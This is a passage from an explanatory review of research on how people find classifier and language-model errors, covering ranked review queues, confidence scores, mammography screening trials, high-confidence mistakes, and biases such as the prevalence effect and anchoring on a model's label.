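Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, tested a different kind of guidance in Sprite, their system for building models that classify video frames or detect objects in them. They used 40 minutes of video from a hospital construction site. One model classified frames by how large the worker appeared, and another drew boxes around workers. Both were more than 90% accurate.

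Twenty employees of a technology company looked for frames the models had got wrong, with 20 minutes for each model. Ten of them searched with a query language, and a researcher helped them write the queries. The other ten could also use two charts. A timeline plotted the models' scores through the video, which made dips and sudden changes easy to see. A scatterplot set one model's scores against another's and showed where they disagreed, such as a frame where the classifier predicted no worker but the detector drew a box around one.

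The charts pointed to likely errors by drawing attention to middling scores, between about 0.4 and 0.7, and to conflicts between models. But Sprite did not sort the frames into a queue, so people had to spot the suspicious places themselves.

Song and colleagues grouped the mistakes into 11 kinds, such as blurred frames or poor light. The ten participants with charts collected 223 frames on which the classifier had failed, and the ten without charts collected 70. For the detector, the totals were 357 and 159. Neighbouring frames in a video are nearly identical, so one long bad stretch can add many frames to these totals, and the number of kinds of mistake found is a better guide. Based on Song and colleagues' averages, a participant with charts found about 6.2 of the 11 kinds for the classifier, compared with 4.0 without charts. For the detector, the averages were 7.0 with charts and 4.7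 without.

Participants' ratings of effort and usability favoured the charts. Song and colleagues report significance tests for these ratings but not for the counts of errors. With ten people in each group, the size of the gain is very uncertain. The gain is in the same direction as Kulesza and colleagues' result, and participants in both studies had several aids at once.

### Screening research abstracts

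Much larger trials have studied people working through a ranked list, but their lists put likely positives first, as document search and medical triage do. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a medical or policy question, reviewers pick the few relevant abstracts from the thousands that a database search returns. Przybyła, Brockmeier and colleagues (2018), in *Prioritising references for systematic reviews with RobotAnalyst*, tested a program that learns from each decision to keep or reject an abstract and moves the abstracts most likely to be relevant to the top.

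Reviewers at two institutions used it for 22 new screenings, with 43,610 decisions in all. They read every abstract, so the researchers could work out afterwards how early the relevant ones had turned up. Their measure is

work saved = 0.95 − share of abstracts read when 95% of the relevant ones have turned up

If a reviewer reaches 95% after reading a quarter of the list, the work saved is 70%. Random order saves about nothing.

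In a controlled part of the study, three reviewers screened each of two collections in three ways.

| How the reviewer chose abstracts | Work saved, tuberculosis | Work saved, behaviour change |
|---|---|---|
| By the program's ranking throughout | 71% | 30% |
| Topics that matched chosen keywords, then the ranking | 70% | 47% |
| Topics that matched chosen keywords, then random order | 12% | −2% |

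Choosing familiar topics gave the reviewer a good start on the tuberculosis abstracts, but the advantage ended when no familiar topics were left. Each cell of the table is one person's work, so differences between reviewers may account for some of the gaps.

In the 17 screenings where reviewers mainly followed the ranking, it saved between 7% and 71% of the work, with an average of 43%, and was significantly better than random order every time. The savings were largest where relevant abstracts were rare. In a collection of 3,760 abstracts on sexual health, of which 1.4% were relevant, the reviewer had seen every relevant abstract after reading 30% of the collection.

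The savings look larger than a reviewer could achieve in practice, for two reasons. First, reviewers can't know during a screening when they have found 95% of the relevant abstracts, and RobotAnalyst had no rule for when to stop. Second, the reviewers' own decisions defined which abstracts were relevant, so the work saved is overstated if they rejected relevant abstracts near the end. For one collection on hospital care, the researchers compared these decisions with those agreed by two other people, who had screened the abstracts without any ranking. By that standard, both people who used the ranking missed more relevant abstracts late in the list, and the junior reviewer's misses began earlier. Przybyła and colleagues suspect complacency. A later section covers how a queue's order affects judgement.

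The study supports the claim that people who follow a ranked list find what they are looking for sooner, even with thousands of items and in their real work. It gives less evidence about whether ranking helps people find a classifier's errors, because RobotAnalyst does not put the abstracts with the least certain predictions at the top.

### Reading mammograms by risk score

The largest randomised trial of score-directed reading is MASAI, in Sweden's breast screening programme. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The program also marked suspicious findings on the images. The score ranks examinations by how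 likely the woman is to have cancer, and radiologists still read all of them.

Like the user study of Kulesza and colleagues, MASAI tested more than one change at once. The score determined how many people read an image and the marks showed them where to look, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women screened in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the control group, while the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The difference was less clear in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, when the rates were 6.1 and 5.1 (p = 0.052), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

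The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, because a higher detection rate does not show that the radiologists missed fewer dangerous cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with ordinary reading, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that limit. So the trial shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on interval cancers, though the 12% reduction could be due to chance.

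Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher in the AI group (80.5%) than in the control group (73.8%). Specificity, the share of healthy women who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both. The gain in sensitivity comes mostly from extra detections, since the AI group had about 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have become apparent within two years. Some may have been harmless, but the expert panel thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

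The Swedish trial used one type of mammography machine and one AI system, mostly with experienced radiologists (The Straits Times, *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*). A much larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, has begun in England (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to a queue of likely errors, although the errors were the radiologists'. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had called it normal, since they might have been wrong. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises the result as favouring two radiologists plus AI over conventional reading.

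### Labels from language models

Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 on language model output simulate the reviewer by replaying known answers, as Brunello and colleagues did. They measure how good an order is, but not how people use it.

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) compares ways of ordering medical records for review. A language model decided whether changes in the drugs given to 136 patients started a new line of treatment, and the study counted how many patients a clinician would have to review before the remaining error fell to 5%. Random order took 112 patients (82%) on average, starting with the lowest stated confidence took 84 (62%), and the paper's own selection method took 63 (46%).

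The gain was smaller in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), which ranked machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, by their risk of error. It estimates that the riskiest 20% of the translations contain 40% of the major errors, and the riskiest 40% contain 63%. That is twice as many as expected in a random 20% of the translations, and about one and a half times as many as expected in a random 40%. A panel of language models decided what counted as an error, so the result depends on how well the panel's verdicts match a human translator's.

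A queue that puts likely errors first can still waste checks on errors that a reviewer cannot repair. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compares a queue ordered by a language model's risk score with one ordered by that score multiplied by a measure of what a review could achieve. In a pilot with 200 items and a review budget of 20%, the two scored almost the same on exposure to wrong answers (0.640 and 0.630, where lower is better). The combined score did better on another error measure, at 0.640 compared with 0.750.

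In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts checked a language model's work on clinical trial documents. They divided up the 40 items with the lowest confidence and disagreed with the model on five (12.5%). They both reviewed another 24 items, chosen at random from the rest, and agreed with the model on all of them. These numbers are too small to settle much. If the five disagreements had been scattered at random over all 64 items, they would all have landed among the 40 about 9% of the time.

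A reviewer's agreement is also doubtful evidence that the model was right, because people tend to accept a label they have already seen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions, some of whom saw a language model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make workers faster, but workers who saw them felt more confident in their work and adopted many of them, which moved the group's labels toward the model's.

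Experts also leave some wrong output uncorrected. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that the score came from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the revised marks of experts who thought it came from an AI were 22% further from the objective rating than those of experts who thought it came from a person. Neither experiment varied the order of the items, so they are evidence only about how many errors reviewers correct among the items they see.

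## Finding errors made with high confidence

Confidence-ordered review leaves the classifier's most confident mistakes until last. In the running example, the high band contains 140 errors among 7,000 messages, and the owner reaches it only after checking all 3,000 messages in the other two bands. The owner then has to read about 50 messages to find each error, compared with about two in the low band and five in the middle band. An owner who can check only 1,000 messages finds none of these 140 errors.

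Errors made with high confidence can also do more damage than other errors. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) argues that people put few safeguards around predictions that look certain, so mistakes in them are less likely to get a second check.

Some confident errors are normal, since 2% of labels with a calibrated score of 0.98 are still wrong. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) compares the number of errors a search finds with the number expected from the confidence scores. Suppose 200 of the 7,000 messages are very short, and 60 of these are in the wrong folder, 15 times the 4 errors expected from their scores. The band as a whole still looks calibrated because the other 6,800 messages contain only 80 errors, an accuracy of 98.8%. Checking the high band at random takes about 50 messages to find each error,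 compared with three or four if the owner thinks of checking the short messages. The methods below look for such groups.

### Where confident errors come from

Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, proves that every wrong prediction has at least one of four causes. One possible cause is wrong labels in the training set. If all the labels are correct, the misclassified item can be added to the set with its correct label and the classifier retrained. If the new classifier gets everything in the set right, the only thing missing was an example like this one. Otherwise, either no classifier could separate these examples using the available features (the properties of the input that the program uses, such as words), or one could and the learning algorithm failed to find it.

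Meek's proof applies to errors at any confidence, but each cause of error in it can produce high-confidence errors. For example, if a classifier lacks the feature that distinguishes an item from similar ones, it will treat the item like the others, possibly with high confidence.

Unfamiliar inputs also cause errors made with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that tells cats from dogs. If all the cats in its training photographs have light fur and all the dogs have dark fur, it will label a light-furred dog as a cat with high confidence. The paper calls such cases "unknown unknowns" because they can't be detected from the confidence score.

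A classifier can learn a consistent mistake in its training labels and repeat it with high confidence. The mistakes it learns can depend on where the labels came from. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to spot hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels from crowdworkers or from language models. GPT-5.2 matched the human balance between false alarms and missed cases, while other set-ups flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition.

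Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) find in *Know When You're Wrong* that reinforcement learning, which rewards a language model for answers that score well, makes the model overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example answers, gave better confidence scores. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, it cut the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. Inflating every confidence score equally would not change the order of a review queue, but the order improved too. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, rose from 0.806 to 0.879, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

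### Counting only the confident errors

Groce and colleagues, who call these errors "surprise failures", looked again at their most accurate simulated classifiers, which were trained on 2,000 examples. They counted an error only if the classifier's confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.9. Confidence order, the best method overall, became useless almost by definition, because the 25 least confident items out of several thousand will rarely include one with a confidence above 0.5.

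Starting with the items least like the training examples worked much better. In three of the six set-ups, it found significantly more high-confidence errors than random picks at every threshold. Starting with the items with the fewest informative words beat random picks at some thresholds in two set-ups. Groce and colleagues had not expected either method to do well, because both select unusual items, and a classifier should have low confidence in those. Their explanation is that an unusual item need not be ambiguous. A text can be unlike anything in the training set and still contain a word or two that strongly indicate the wrong class.

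The distance method did poorly for the naive Bayes classifier on the 20 discussion groups. Several groups cover overlapping subjects, so Groce and colleagues suspect that most errors there were posts that could belong to two groups, and that unusual posts often had the right label. Picking typical items also failed, although Groce and colleagues had expected it to find confident errors because typical items get high scores.

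In the user study, the classifier labeled a post asking what the Mission Aviation Fellowship does (number 20635) as being about computers. This was one of the five errors that participants found least often. Each cue gave the post a different priority, on a scale where 1 means "check this first".

| Cue | Priority of message 20635 | Participants who found it | Participants who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
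| Confidence | 0.14 | 9 | 15 |
| Unlike the training messages | 0.58 | 11 | 14 |
| Few informative words | 1.00 | 19 | 4 |

The classifier was confident in its label, and the message was fairly similar to others about computers. But it contained none of the 20 informative words, so the word cue put it at the top. This one message was chosen because it was hard to find, and across all 30 errors participants found fewer with the word cue than with the confidence cue. Groce and colleagues say that confident errors were too rare in sets of 200 messages for a statistical test. They suggest combining the orders, for example with a weighted average.

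To measure distance, the owner needs the training examples and a way to compare them with new items. Groce and colleagues compare the words that two texts contain and average the result over the whole training set. A buyer of a finished classifier usually has no access to its training data. The word cue needs only a list of informative words, which the owner can write by hand, but it doesn't suit inputs with few features.

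Lakkaraju and colleagues' method also uses the reviewer's answers. It groups the items by similarity and confidence, has the reviewer check some from each group, and then has them check more from the groups where errors have turned up. It works only if the features used to form the groups separate the pockets of errors from everything else.

### Rules that an output should obey

A reviewer who knows something about the subject can sometimes tell that a label is wrong without reading the item. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turn this knowledge into short programs. Each one takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how badly they break a rule. For example:

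- A car should not vanish from one frame of a video and reappear in the next.
- Three vehicles should not overlap almost completely.
- A self-driving car's camera and its laser scanner should detect the same objects.
- A heart-rhythm classifier should not switch from one diagnosis to another and back within 30 seconds.

Every rule took fewer than 60 lines of code. To see how often a broken rule meant a real error, Kang and colleagues inspected 50 flagged cases for each rule and found a wrong output in 88% to 100% of them, depending on the rule. They did not measure how many errors the rules missed, and the television footage they used for one rule was already known to be troublesome.

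The model was very confident in some of these errors. The researchers took the ten most confident errors that each of the three rules for street video had caught. These reached the 94th percentile of confidence, meaning the model was more confident about only 6% of the objects it detected. A queue that started with the least confident predictions would have put them near the end.

To write a rule, someone must be able to guess what kind of mistake the model makes, and most rules need several outputs that should agree, such as those for neighbouring frames. The owner of the 10,000 messages could require that replies in one conversation get the same topic, and then read every conversation where the classifier assigned more than one. A message on its own, like 20635, would not break such a rule.

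### Searching around chosen examples

People can also look for pockets of errors without knowing what they contain. *AnchorViz* (Chen, Suh and colleagues, 2018) presents a display for doing this. The user drags an example to the edge of a circle, where it becomes an "anchor", and the program moves every other item closer to the anchors whose words it shares. Each item's colour shows its predicted label, so an error can stand out as a dot of the wrong colour. In the paper's example, a food writer building a classifier for recipe pages makes an anchor from restaurant menus, which are not recipes. The classifier has labelled some pages near this anchor "recipe", but they turn out to advertise catering. The writer corrects the labels and makes a catering anchor to look for more such pages.

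Sixteen employees of a software company tried the display for 20 minutes each, with a classifier for pages about cooking. The researchers had deliberately weakened the classifier by removing 25 of its 37 features. It still got all its training examples right but only 75.8% of a separate test set. It mislabeled about a quarter of the pages that participants could explore, and nearly all of these errors persisted even when the mislabeled page was added to the training set. Chen and colleagues call the persistent errors feature blindness errors, and they correspond to Meek's missing features.

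Participants found 40.9 errors each on average, but the number varied widely. All but one had a higher share of errors among their items than random sampling, stratified random sampling (which draws evenly across the range of scores) or uncertainty sampling (which is close to confidence order). Of the first 50 items from uncertainty sampling, 47.8% were errors, but only 8.7% were feature blindness errors, which come from missing features. All but one participant also had a higher rate of feature blindness errors than any of the three samplers.

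The comparison favors the participants because their task was to find and label pages on which they disagreed with the classifier. Correct predictions they looked at and skipped did not count, while every item a sampler picked did. The study also had no group using a simpler display. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the items found, with all 37 features restored, every participant's version beat the one from uncertainty sampling, but only three beat the versions from random sampling. The method needs a person who understands the subject and has time to explore, and a measure of similarity that puts related items close together.

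### Confident errors in language models

A language model's stated confidence can be hard to use because it may be nearly constant. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small model that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%, with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. They also trained a program to recognise the confident errors from 15 visible features, such as length, readability and hedging words, but its AUROC was only 0.55. Asking the same question five times and comparing the answers did better, with 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematical word problems.

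Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal an error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question 15 more times and called an error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. A standard measure of how much the answers vary detected the other errors with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but self-consistent errors with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54. In two families of open models, larger versions made far fewer of the other errors, but as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

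In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. On 77% of the question runs, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. Accepting such answers unchecked would let through nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

Slightly changing the input may not expose these errors either. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini was wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8 on 21% of 532 yes-or-no factual questions. Okutomi then added noise to the same questions inside three open models, whose internal states moved about as much on the questions GPT-4.1-mini had got confidently wrong as on those it had got confidently right. This test is indirect because the errors came from a different model. Telling GPT-4.1-mini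 to check itself and allowing it to decline cut the confident errors to 6% of the questions, but it then answered only 57% of the questions, and somebody would have to handle the rest.

A second model can help find errors that the first model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared answers across five open models of similar size. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most self-consistent, the wrong ones differed more from the other models' answers than the right ones did. On short factual questions, adding this disagreement to the usual measure of self-consistency raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for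 GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It helped most on tasks with a single right answer and less on summaries, because two good summaries can differ a great deal.

Disagreement between models doesn't reveal mistakes they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

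These results don't conflict with the 9.6%, which also counts the questions that the second model got right. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so some other model had the correct answer for about five in six of the best model's errors. But weaker models also disagree with the best one when it is right, so a reviewer who reads every disputed item will read many correct labels. Finding errors through disagreement is harder with fixed labels than with open questions because there are fewer ways to be wrong, and with only two labels, two models that are both wrong always agree.

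### A mixed queue and its price

The simplest protection is for the owner to use most of the checks on the low band and the rest on messages drawn at random from the high band. This needs no training data, rules or second model. The table shows what a perfect reviewer with 1,000 checks would expect to find.

| Checks in the low band | Random checks in the high band | Errors found, low band | Errors found, high band | Errors given up |
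|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 460 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 | 100 | 414 | 2 | 44 |
| 800 | 200 | 368 | 4 | 88 |
| 500 | 500 | 230 | 10 | 220 |

With 200 random checks, the owner finds 372 errors instead of 460, and accuracy after the review is 93.7% instead of 94.6%. A check in the low-confidence band finds 23 times as many errors as one in the high-confidence band, so the four high-confidence errors that the random checks find would be enough to justify them only if such an error did the owner at least 23 times as much harm as a low-confidence one.

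In return for the 88 errors, the owner mainly gets clues about where to find others. If the high band contains the pocket of short messages described above, 200 random checks have about an 82% chance of finding at least one of its 60 errors. An owner who notices that the message is short can then read the other short messages, 30% of which are errors. That is lower than the low band's 46% but higher than the middle band's 20%, so the pocket is the best place to look once the low band is finished. The owner can also send every short message to review from then on, whatever its score. But one error may not be enough to reveal the pattern, and the sample would probably miss a pocket with only five errors.

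The random checks also test the scores. If the high band were only 90% accurate, the owner would find about 20 errors in it instead of 4. A later section explains how to estimate accuracy from such a count.

An owner with a good cue can use half of the 200 checks on the high-band messages that are least like the training examples or that break a rule, and the other half on a random sample. The guided half should turn up more errors if the cue suits the model's mistakes, while the random half can turn up kinds of error that nobody thought of. When Kang and colleagues used their rules to choose new training examples, they similarly drew a quarter of each round's items at random from across the rules, so that a rule that had found little so far still got some checks.

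## How the queue changes the reviewer's judgment

An ordered queue starts with many errors and ends with few. In the running example, 46% of the first 1,000 messages have wrong labels, 20% of the next 2,000, and 2% of the last 7,000. In experiments, how people judge an item depends partly on the items around it and on whether they can see the classifier's label or score. The calculations so far have assumed that a reviewer judges a message the same way wherever it is in the list.

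### The prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare and raise more false alarms when targets are common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence of it from radiology and airport baggage screening. When a reviewer checks a classifier's predictions, the targets are the wrong labels, so a miss means approving a wrong label and a false alarm means rejecting a correct one.

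Signal detection theory, a standard account of such judgments, explains the effect as a shift in the reviewer's cut-off for rejecting a label. The reviewer judges how wrong each message's label looks and rejects it if it looks wrong enough. Wrong labels look worse on average, but some correct ones look wrong too, so any cut-off leads to some mistakes. With a stricter cut-off, the reviewer misses more wrong labels but rejects fewer correct ones.

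Suppose the impressions of correct labels and of wrong labels each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average wrong label looks *d* units worse than the average correct one. The cut-off that leads to the fewest mistakes, measured from the average correct label, is

cut-off = *d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) ÷ *d*

where *p* is the share of wrong labels among the messages being read. At this point a label is as likely to be wrong as right. If half of the labels are wrong, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off is midway between the two averages. It rises as errors become rarer, because a label that looks odd is then more likely to be a correct one. The table applies the formula to the running example with *d* = 2.

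| Band | Wrong labels | Cut-off | Wrong labels approved | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46% | 1.08 | 18% (82 of 460) | 14% (76 of 540) |
| Middle | 20% | 1.69 | 38% (152 of 400) | 4.5% (72 of 1,600) |
| High | 2% | 2.95 | 83% (116 of 140) | 0.2% (11 of 6,860) |

This reviewer can tell right from wrong equally well in all three bands, but needs stronger evidence to reject a label in the high band and so approves most of the errors there. Using the low band's cut-off in the high band would catch 91 more errors but also reject about 950 more correct labels. The shift in cut-off does harm only if missing an error is much worse than checking a correct label again. The example also assumes that errors are equally hard to see in every band, but a person may easily recognise some of the classifier's most confident mistakes.

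Epping and colleagues measured the effect by reanalysing two experiments that Trueblood and colleagues published in 2021. Students sorted photographs of white blood cells, all from one set of 300, into cancerous cells, called blasts, and others. In the first experiment, 39 students worked through blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were blasts. In the second, 57 students worked through blocks with 50% blasts and blocks with either 10% or 90%. The students knew the share before each block and got no feedback during the main task. In both experiments, misses fell and false alarms rose as blasts became more common. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

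Taking a majority vote among several people usually removes individual mistakes, and it lowered both error rates in most blocks, but it made misses more frequent in the 10% blocks. If each person is right with probability *q*, a majority of three is right with probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*), which is lower than *q* whenever *q* is below one half. If all blasts were equally hard to recognise, then at a miss rate of 51.1% a majority of three would miss 51.7% of them and a majority of seven 52.4%. The loss is small, but an owner who pays seven people to review each item expects a large gain.

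The cut-off may be only part of the explanation. Epping and colleagues note that earlier research attributes the effect to biases both in how people evaluate evidence and in how they respond.

People shift their answers even when nobody tells them how common the targets are. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 78 people whether two photographs showed the same face, with an AI's answer beside each pair. The faces differed in 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs, depending on the block. In the 10% and 5% blocks, participants leaned towards answering "match", but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They did somewhat worse on mismatches in the 10% block, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). The test was weak because each block had 40 pairs, with only four mismatches in the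 10% block and two in the 5% block. An earlier face-matching experiment by Papesh and Goldinger found that people missed more mismatches when these were rare. Kokje and colleagues point out that its participants, unlike their own, received feedback on their answers.

### The same document among different neighbours

In document search, the mix of items has moved people's judgments in the opposite direction. *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification* (Roegiest and Cormack, 2016) reports a laboratory study in which people judged whether documents were relevant to a topic. Some participants saw a set of documents mixed with others chosen at random or because a classifier's predictions for them were uncertain, and judged the set relevant 54% of the time. Other participants saw the same set mixed with documents that a classifier had rated most likely to be relevant,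 and judged it relevant only 42% of the time (p < 0.0002).

The prevalence effect should produce the reverse, with people who see many relevant documents saying "relevant" more readily. Roegiest and Cormack note that their result agrees with a 2010 study by Smucker and Jethani, in which people were more likely to call a document relevant when it appeared in a list with few relevant ones. A likely explanation is that people compare documents, so one that touches on the topic looks relevant beside unrelated documents and marginal beside documents devoted to it. People can shift their standard for relevance because it is a matter of degree, whereas a cell either is or is not a blast.

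Both effects may occur in a queue of predictions. Near the end, the reviewer rarely meets an error and may stop expecting one, but a doubtful label may also stand out among dozens of plainly correct ones. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how clear the categories are. The screening study with RobotAnalyst fits the prevalence effect better, since reviewers missed relevant abstracts more often late in the list, where such abstracts were rare. Fatigue could have caused the same pattern.

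An owner may not notice the change from the reviewer's speed. Roegiest reports in *On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery* that people in the same experiment took about the same time per judgment regardless of how the documents had been chosen.

### Seeing the classifier's label

A reviewer usually sees the label before judging whether it is right, and this can sway the judgment. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested this with a search task. People had to say whether any of the ten shapes in an image was a perfect T. The distractors looked like a T with an off-centre crossbar. In one experiment, 37 people worked without help and found about 74% of the targets. In the next, 208 people saw a box around the shape that a model had supposedly picked out. The researchers drew the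 boxes themselves so that they could set the model's accuracy anywhere from 50% to 95%.

The boxes helped when they were right, and people's overall accuracy rose with the model's. But when the model had missed a target, people found it less often than those who had worked without any boxes, even though Matzen and colleagues had recruited more reliable workers for the experiment with boxes. People were better at spotting a box drawn around the wrong shape than a missed target, since they only had to look inside the box. They still accepted significantly more of these false alarms from the model that was right 95% of the time than from the one that was right 50% of the time (p < 0.05). Matzen and colleagues compare this to the prevalence effect, treating the model's errors as the rare targets.

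The evidence that people notice fewer errors from more accurate models is not firm. Each participant with the 95% model saw only two plain false alarms. In a third experiment, with 587 people and models that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, the tendency was the same, but the difference was not significant.

Kokje and colleagues found that people also tended to follow the label in face matching. In an experiment with 94 people, an AI that was right on about 93% of the pairs raised people's overall accuracy, but when its answer was wrong, people did worse than when they saw no answer. Each person completed three blocks, one with the AI described as right 95% of the time, one with the figure given as 70%, and one with no figure. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks. Kokje and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people followed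 the AI's answers even after being told to ignore them.

When reviewers are looking for errors, overall accuracy is a misleading measure of whether showing them the model's label helps. Seeing a correct label makes people more likely to approve it, but that label would have stayed in place without review. Review improves the labels only when people reject wrong ones, and seeing a wrong label makes them less likely to reject it.

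Reviewers may accept more mistakes from a more accurate classifier, which can cancel the benefit of its accuracy. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021), 54 people sorted 79 customer questions into 21 categories. People were right 72% of the time without a model's help and 79% of the time with a weak model, whose top suggestion was right 44% of the time. With a stronger model, whose top suggestion was right 59% of the time, they were right 78% of the time, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. People accepted 11% of the weak model's wrong suggestions and 26% of the stronger model's, or about five mistakes per person with the weak model and eight or nine with the stronger one. Desmond and colleagues suspect that the weak model made people more cautious because it was often very confident and wrong.

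### Seeing the classifier's confidence

The experiments give little evidence that a confidence score helps reviewers decide which labels to doubt, though in principle it should. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021), in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, showed 200 people film plots that a classifier had assigned to two or three genres. Each person judged whether all the genres were right for 40 films, ten with each of four versions of the screen. Half of the assignments contained a mistake. People knew that the system could be wrong, but not how often.

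| Shown with the plot | Agreed with the classifier | Correct decisions | Wrong assignments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 57.7% | 66% |
| Confidence scores | 74% | 57.7% | 67% |
| Highlighted sentences | 70% | 60.4% | 59% |
| Both | 71% | 62.2% | 59% |

The highlighted sentences were those that influenced the classifier's decision most. The last column can be calculated from the two before it because exactly half of the assignments were wrong. Scores alone did not change accuracy, though people found the task easier with them. Scores and highlighting together raised accuracy significantly, and most of that gain came from the highlighting. Even with both, people missed well over half of the mistakes.

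Desmond's participants accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than these participants did, perhaps because they had to pick a label from a list instead of answering yes or no. The film task was also harder, since one wrong genre out of three made the whole assignment wrong.

In a smaller study, *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2023), 30 graduates and graduate students checked the topics that a classifier had given to medical articles, again with half of them wrong. They were right 63.1% of the time with scores and highlighting and 60.0% without, but the difference was not significant. The 3.1-point gain is close to the 4.5 points in the film study, so the results may differ mainly because this study was smaller. With scores and highlighting, people also took longer (120 seconds per article instead of 105) and felt much surer of their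 decisions (5.2 instead of 3.7 on a seven-point scale).

In interviews after the medical task, 21 of the 30 participants said they used the score to form a first guess before reading the article, and a high score led them to expect an easy decision. Two said they went along with the score when they were very unsure. Three may have misread a score near 50% as "somewhat confident", when it meant the classifier was almost undecided. A reviewer who spends less effort on high scores will miss more high-confidence errors. Hiding the number does not prevent this in a list sorted by confidence, because an item's position shows roughly how high its score is.

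Showing people an AI's confidence scores can change how often they follow its predictions without making their decisions more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), 72 people made their own prediction before they saw the AI's. Those who also saw its confidence followed it more often when the confidence was above 80%, but their final accuracy did not improve. According to Desmond and colleagues, the explanation offered at the time was that the people and the AI performed about equally well and rarely disagreed.

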